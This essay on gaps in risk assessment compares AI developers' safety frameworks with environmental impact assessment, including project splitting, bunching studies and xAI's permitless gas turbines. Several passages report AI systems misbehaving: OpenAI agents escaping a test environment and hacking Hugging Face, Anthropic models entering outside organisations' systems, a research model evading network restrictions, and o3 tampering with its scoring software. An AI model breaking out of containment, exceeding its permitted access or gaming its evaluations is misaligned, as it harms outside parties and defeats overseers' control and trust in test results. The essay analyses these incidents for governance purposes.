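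Anthropic revised its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, twice in spring 2025, with versions taking effect on 31 March and 14 May. Both versions open by summarising Anthropic's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. In the March version, the ASL-3 security standard required protection against theft by Anthropic's own employees. The May version excluded "sophisticated insiders" from that requirement, meaning people who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process the model weights. Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for its new model, Claude Opus 4.

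Anthropic presented the change as minor. ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop people with little expertise from using a model to make biological or chemical weapons, and Anthropic argued that stolen weights account for little of that risk. Such people would more likely try to bypass the safeguards on the public product, and the deployment half of ASL-3 addresses that.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of weakening its own security requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. He thought the change might be large, because people outside the company did not know how many employees could get access to the relevant systems. Criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not secure against its own staff may not be secure against outside attackers. He also pointed out that ASL-3 has to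 remain adequate until a model reaches the next level. By then the weights may be much more valuable, and people other than amateur weapon-makers may want to steal them.

The dates fit Greenblatt's accusation. Anthropic had been preparing ASL-3 before any of its models required it, so it knew in May that it might soon have to meet the standard. But no document shows that Anthropic would have failed the March version or that it changed the wording for that reason. The preparation also counts in Anthropic's favour, because the company put new protections in place before establishing that Opus 4 needed them.

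A company that cannot yet protect its weights from trusted engineers does better to admit this than to claim a standard it has not met. Anthropic could have kept the requirement, activated the other protections, reported that the insider requirement was still unmet and given a date for meeting it. Readers could then have followed up on the gap. After the edit, Anthropic could report full compliance with ASL-3 without adding any protections.

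### Models in training, in tests and in staff use

An AI agent inside a developer's own systems can have much the same access as an employee. OpenAI's staff can give a model access to the internet and to the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on the company's safety measures. Members of the public using ChatGPT cannot give a model that kind of access.

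Most published assessments appear too late to cover this period. OpenAI publishes a system card when a model launches, but by then the model has been trained and tested, and staff may have used it. Developers have practical reasons to wait. A model changes throughout training, so an early assessment soon goes out of date, and a developer can watch its own staff more closely than it can watch millions of customers.

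METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, said in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that testing a model only after training gives outsiders limited assurance, and suggested testing during development too. In 5 of 24 attempts at one programming task, METR caught o3 tampering with the software that measured its score. METR did not think this made o3 a significant catastrophic risk.

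OpenAI's 2025 framework covered some internal use. It applied to "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advanced what AI could do. A model with High cybersecurity capability needed safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company, and one with Critical capability needed them during development. OpenAI also warned that a model able to get past its isolated test environments or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

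The coverage still had gaps. A model below these thresholds could be trained or tested without triggering the rules for internal use. The framework's chapter on measuring capabilities describes tests as a way to discover danger but does not require an assessment of the danger of running them. OpenAI had named the ability to act alone for long periods as a concern, but had put it in a research category without thresholds.

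### What the companies disclosed in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The hack involved two models, one of them unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack.

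Anthropic then checked its own tests and found break-ins too, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models, one of them for internal use only, had entered the systems of three outside organisations, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest case was in April, and the company had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, according to Reuters.

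OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, this time during training. A research model got past network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

These cases show that a model can harm outsiders before anyone decides whether to release it. A wider framework or a fuller system card might not have prevented the harm. The immediate failures were in how the test and training environments were isolated, and a developer could assess that risk in writing and still configure a network badly. An assessment might have prompted someone to check the network, but no published account shows that it would have.

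### What each company added afterwards

OpenAI initially suspended some tasks in which models could run code or reach the internet, then introduced stricter isolation and continuous security testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Its new monitoring system was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

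In the meantime, the old framework still led OpenAI to pause internal work on a coming model, Astra, on 7 August. The pause was to last until the work met stricter security controls, because Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that rating, which the company had never given to a model before. A test result could interrupt internal work because cybersecurity was a tracked category with a threshold that applied during development, whereas persuasion no longer had such a threshold.

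In September OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. A safety case, long used for nuclear plants and railways, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI described its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, with separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Under the new process, it wants stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and it accepts that this will slow its releases. By then it was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

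A safety case for training moves the assessment earlier than a system card does, because it has to support the decision to start or continue a training run rather than the decision to release a finished model. OpenAI still judges its own argument, so the value of the process depends partly on who can check the evidence.

In November, OpenAI gave some access to four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems as each evaluation requires. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether models tried to do so during internal use. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

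Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups but argued that the arrangement fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Altman had said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, but the four groups receive only the access each evaluation needs. The arrangement is still a considerable change from the usual practice of inviting testers shortly before a release, because the first assessments concentrate on training and internal use.

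Anthropic also halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Its pledge on independent evaluators followed in September. It had rewritten its framework in February, before it disclosed the break-ins. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires regular risk reports and sets rules for their scope, timing and external review, so its assessments no longer depend only on the cards for individual releases.

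### What SB 53 and the EU code require

Two sets of rules now limit how far a developer can leave internal use out. The first is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. On internal use, such a developer must:

- explain in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight
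- review its assessments and safeguards before it uses a model extensively inside the company, as well as before release
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

The summaries go to the state, not the public. The Act also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A developer could therefore comply fully without publishing anything about the risk of smaller break-ins during tests.

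The second is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily and can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to assess the most severe risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Their reports to the EU's AI Office must describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, supervise or test other models. But the AI Act's duties generally apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

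OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules. Under the framework, risk assessment applies to models released externally, "and in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". This appears narrower than SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk from internal use generally and mentions evasion of oversight as one example. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond the legal minimum, so the two documents together may cover more.

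The same document covers persuasion again, now under the name of harmful manipulation. OpenAI includes it, with election interference and influence campaigns as examples, because the EU code lists it among the severe risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI set three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but none for manipulation, so there is still no level of persuasive ability at which it would hold back a model. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and repeats its view that monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand.

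On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its tests, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. He called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of a culture that put growth above safety. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled.

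Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and take any profits from practices he considers risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

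## How common omission is, and what surveys show about its effects

The seven cases are known because somebody disputed them, so they cannot show how often assessments leave components out. To find that out, researchers have to look at many projects, including those nobody disputed. The available studies measure only related things, such as how many projects fall just below the size at which an assessment becomes compulsory.

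### Research on project splitting

In *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment*, Enríquez de Salamanca (2016) reviewed research, legislation, court rulings and practice, mainly in Spain, and concluded that splitting is much more common than people generally accept. The actual rate is hard to know because courts see a split project only if somebody sues, and unchallenged splits leave few traces.

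Most efforts against splitting have focused on developers who want to avoid an EIA, but Enríquez de Salamanca found a more complicated problem, with different ways of splitting and different reasons for it. Ghirxi (2023) explains in *Examining ‘Salami-Slicing’ in Environmental Impact Assessment* that a developer can divide a project into phases or by territory. When a project is divided by territory, a national border can create a gap in assessment that nobody planned. For example, IEMA, a professional body for environmental managers, describes a power line between Italy and Austria. The Italian section needed an EIA, but the Austrian section was too short to need one under Austrian rules. The courts ruled that the assessment should have covered the whole line.

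Ghirxi interviewed ten people in Malta, including officials, consultants, developers and environmental campaigners, about what makes splitting possible. They mentioned developers' resistance to EIAs, weak governance, political influence and poor public participation. These are plausible causes, but ten interviews are too few to measure how much each one matters.

Enríquez de Salamanca recommends several remedies:

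- stronger strategic environmental assessment, which examines whole plans and programmes before individual projects
- more involvement of the authority that approves the project
- explicit bans on splitting
- case-by-case decisions on whether a project needs an EIA, instead of size thresholds
- compulsory scoping
- no exclusion of project parts during the EIA.

The last of these would apply most directly to cases like Starship and Trans Mountain, where the assessment had already begun. But a ban on excluding parts would need an exception for parts the developer has really abandoned.

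Proving that a developer split a project on purpose is hard. Pouikli and Tsakalogianni (2022), in *Criteria for Identifying Splitting of Projects (Salami-Slicing) Tactic*, compared Greek court rulings and administrative practice with EU case law, including the European Court of Justice's *Regione Puglia* ruling. They propose criteria that would work as rebuttable presumptions, so an authority would treat a scheme that met them as split unless the developer showed otherwise. This would help authorities that cannot prove intent, but it would make honest developers who build in phases justify themselves.

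### What small projects add up to

Trentino, a mountainous region of northern Italy, already uses the case-by-case method for medium-sized projects. Officials have 45 days to read a short report, which mostly draws on existing data, and decide whether the project needs a full EIA. They inform the public but have no formal duty to consult it. The largest projects go straight to a full EIA, and the smallest are exempt.

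In *Land take and the effectiveness of project screening in Environmental Impact Assessment*, Geneletti, Biasiolli and Morrison-Saunders studied 217 projects that entered this system between 2001 and 2015. Of these, 107 had a full EIA and 110 had only the short procedure. They compared each project's footprint with a land cover map to measure how much farmland and natural land it took. The shares in the table are calculated from the study's figures in hectares.

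| Type of project | Land taken (hectares) | Share taken by projects without a full EIA |
|---|---|---|
| Ski areas | 860 | 18% |
| Quarries | 790 | 41% |
| Roads | 245 | 40% |
| Small urban developments | 191 | 43% |
| All | 2,086 | 31% |

Geneletti and colleagues give the overall share as 40.8 per cent, but their figures add up to 31 per cent. The higher number roughly matches the total without ski areas. Either way, projects that seemed too small for a full EIA together took a large amount of land.

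The study shows that judging projects one at a time can miss a large total. It does not show that anyone split a project, because the 110 projects may all have been separate, and a full EIA might not have saved any land. A related problem is that studying the cumulative effects of two developments is generally a narrower exercise than assessing them as one project, according to Local Government Lawyer, a British legal publication.

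The officials' case-by-case decisions did not consistently send the projects that took the most land to a full EIA. The ski areas they sent took about six times as much land on average as those they did not. But the four quarries they sent averaged 2.5 hectares, compared with 8.9 for the other 36. Geneletti and colleagues acknowledge that officials may have been more worried about water or health at those four quarries. Still, replacing thresholds with case-by-case decisions makes the system depend on the officials' judgment and on the information in the short report.

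### Projects just below a threshold

Researchers can look for avoidance by counting projects of each size. If companies ignored a threshold, the number of projects would normally change gradually from one size to the next. An unexpectedly large number of projects just below the threshold, which economists call bunching, suggests that some companies chose the size of their projects because of the rule. The evidence is stronger if the bunching appears only after the rule changes, since companies may choose a round number for other reasons.

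Sneeringer and Key (2012), in *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size*, used this method on American pig farms. In 2003 the US government tightened its manure rules for farms above a certain size, which was 2,500 pigs for the type of farm they studied. The distribution of farm sizes was smooth around that number in 2002 but had a sharp break there by 2007. Sneeringer and Key estimated that 8 per cent of the farms near the threshold avoided the rules by staying just below it, and up to 23 per cent did so in some states.

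This is a rate of avoidance for pollution rules, not for environmental assessment. Also, a farm that keeps 2,400 pigs instead of 2,600 really is smaller, which is different from building something large and presenting it as several small projects.

Evidence from India comes closer to showing that companies split projects. In 2006 the government reformed environmental clearance for mines, but mines under 5 hectares remained exempt until a court ruling in 2012. Pande and Sudarshan (2019), in *Harnessing transparency initiatives to improve India’s environmental clearance process*, found that between 2006 and 2007 the number of new leases for 5 to 15 hectares fell by 73, while the number for smaller mines rose by 242. If companies had divided each of 73 mines into three, that would account for 219 of the additional small ones. The number of leases above 15 hectares hardly changed.

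*Lease Splitting and Dirty Entrants* (Balietti, Page and colleagues, 2018) also found that leases bunched just below 5 hectares, using data from 2000 to 2013. The timing makes it very likely that the reform caused much of the change. But lease counts cannot show which small mines were once part of a larger plan, and some may have belonged to new companies that never wanted a larger mine.

### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

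AI data centres need so much electricity that some companies build power plants for them. The data centre, its permanent power plant and any temporary generators may then need separate permits, or none.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group opposed to the gas turbines at xAI's first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, counted as many as 35 of them. Together they could generate 421 megawatts. The county health department had argued that it could not require permits for "mobile" turbines used for less than 364 days. In July 2025 it issued a permit for 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 megawatts, according to *xAI dobio dozvole za 15 generatora prirodnog gasa*, a Serbian news report from PC Press. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI removed the other 20.

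xAI put the power plant for its second Memphis data centre about a mile away in Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi. The number of temporary turbines there grew quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Temporary turbines at Southaven |
|---|---|
| April | At least 27 |
| July | 59 |
| October | 69 |

None of these turbines had an air permit. In March 2026 xAI got a permit for 41 permanent turbines, and it has said it will remove the temporary ones by July 2027, according to *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* on the Italian news site TecnoAndroid.

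The company had an official basis for running the temporary turbines. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator wrote that it understood the turbines would be mobile and temporary because they would stay on trailers. They could run for up to 12 months without a permit. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the regulator later gave some of them another five months because the permanent turbines were late. Power equipment is scarce, and some buyers wait more than five years for a large turbine.

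However, the temporary turbines supplied the data centre until the permanent plant was ready, so they would be hard to treat as separate from the data centre or the plant under the independent utility test for construction projects. The US Environmental Protection Agency had also contradicted the mobile-source argument in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

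The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the case but refused its request to dismiss the suit. On 30 October she also refused xAI's request for dismissal. She held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

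Brown has not decided whether xAI is liable, and as of early November she had not ruled on the NAACP's request to stop the turbines while the case continues. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reported on 30 November that the federal government was asking for permission to appeal. The state regulator says the ruling does not bind it because it is not a party to the case.

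The same regulator has accused xAI of starting construction on about 30 acres in Southaven without the necessary water permits. The company told investors the fines could reach $6.1 million, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. The turbine dispute differs because it is about whether the turbines needed permission at all.

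Other data centres have raised similar questions. Holzman reports in *Consider the Lobstermen Affected by New York’s Empire Wind* that the city of Eagan, Minnesota, has sued a developer for running "temporary chillers" on trailers without local permits. She had not seen a dispute over chillers before, but says diesel generators on mobile platforms have repeatedly been an issue.

### Surveys of AI frameworks and safety reports

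Surveys of AI developers examine what the companies promise or publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it organises decisions about them.

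Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so known methods could have closed much of the shortfall.

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. They listed a few categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, but did not describe how they would find a danger outside the list. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. Without a record of each change and its reason, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a lower standard, as with OpenAI's removal of persuasion and Anthropic's change to its insider-threat standard.

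The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice than its framework promises. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and some of their judgments were subjective. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, and OpenAI has said it is rewriting its own.

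A 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, shows which tests for severe risks each of seven developers reported for one of its leading models.

| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | AI research | Deception and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 Opus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
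| OpenAI, o3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | By outside testers |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Yes, no details | Yes, no details | None | None |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None | None | None | None |
| xAI, Grok 3 | None | None | None | None |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | None | None | None | None |

The developers reported tests for 14 of the 28 combinations of model and risk, including two that Meta reported without details. "None" means the developer published no test, though it may have run one. The table is also out of date for some companies, such as xAI, which later published biology and hacking results for Grok 4.20.

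Neither survey measures the kind of omission in the OpenAI and Grok cases. The Institute counted tests of a model in each area of risk, but did not record whether the tests covered every product built on it. OpenAI has an entry in every column for o3, although it published no separate card for the stronger o3-pro. A survey that listed each product's tools, settings and users beside the tests would be much more useful for finding such gaps.

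### Effects on decisions, conditions and public scrutiny

The worked example of project splitting shows that omitting a component could lead an authority to approve a project it would otherwise have refused, but none of these studies tests whether this happens. Researchers would need to compare decisions on similar projects with and without the disputed component. The Trans Mountain case allows this comparison for one project, which the cabinet approved both times. In India, many small mines avoided the clearance decision, but nobody knows how many the authorities would have refused.

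There is better evidence that projects do more damage when they escape environmental requirements. Balietti and colleagues found significantly more deforestation per hectare of leased land in Indian districts where a higher proportion of mines were small. *Size-based regulation and water quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2025) examined the effects in Iowa of the same 2003 rules that Sneeringer and Key studied. Ammonia concentrations fell by 6 to 8 percentage points downstream of large pig farms, but pollution rose downstream of exempt medium-sized ones. The rules had little discernible effect on overall water quality because the number of medium-sized farms had grown.

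These results do not prove that the missing requirements caused all the damage. Districts with many small mines may differ in other ways, and larger Indian mines that still needed clearance also began clearing forest earlier after the reform. The studies also concern exempt projects, so they are only indirect evidence about approved projects whose assessments left out one component.

xAI's turbines give a rough idea of what a permit can add. The Memphis permit limits 15 turbines to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and requires emission controls. The NAACP estimates that 27 turbines at Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons. Per megawatt, that is about ten times the Memphis limit. But the Southaven figure is an estimate of potential emissions by one side in a lawsuit, and actual emissions may be lower.

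The loss of public scrutiny is the easiest effect to document. The 110 Trentino projects without a full EIA had no formal public consultation, and customers of three of the seven AI developers could not read any results in the Institute's four areas of risk. It is much harder to show that more scrutiny would have changed what the companies did.

Pande and Sudarshan tried to measure the effects of public hearings for Indian mines. Before 2006, only mines above 25 hectares had to hold a hearing. A reform that year extended the requirement to mines between 5 and 25 hectares, so the researchers could compare how the two groups changed. Among 134 mines, they found no significant effect of the hearings on costs, clearance time, deforestation or pollution.

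The sample was too small to rule out an important effect. If hearings had shortened the clearance process by 20 per cent, the study would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting it. The researchers also could not measure some possible benefits, such as local jobs. Mines reportedly often broke the rules for hearings, which included publishing a draft of the assessment 30 days in advance. If local people had not seen the draft, they had little chance to notice what it left out.
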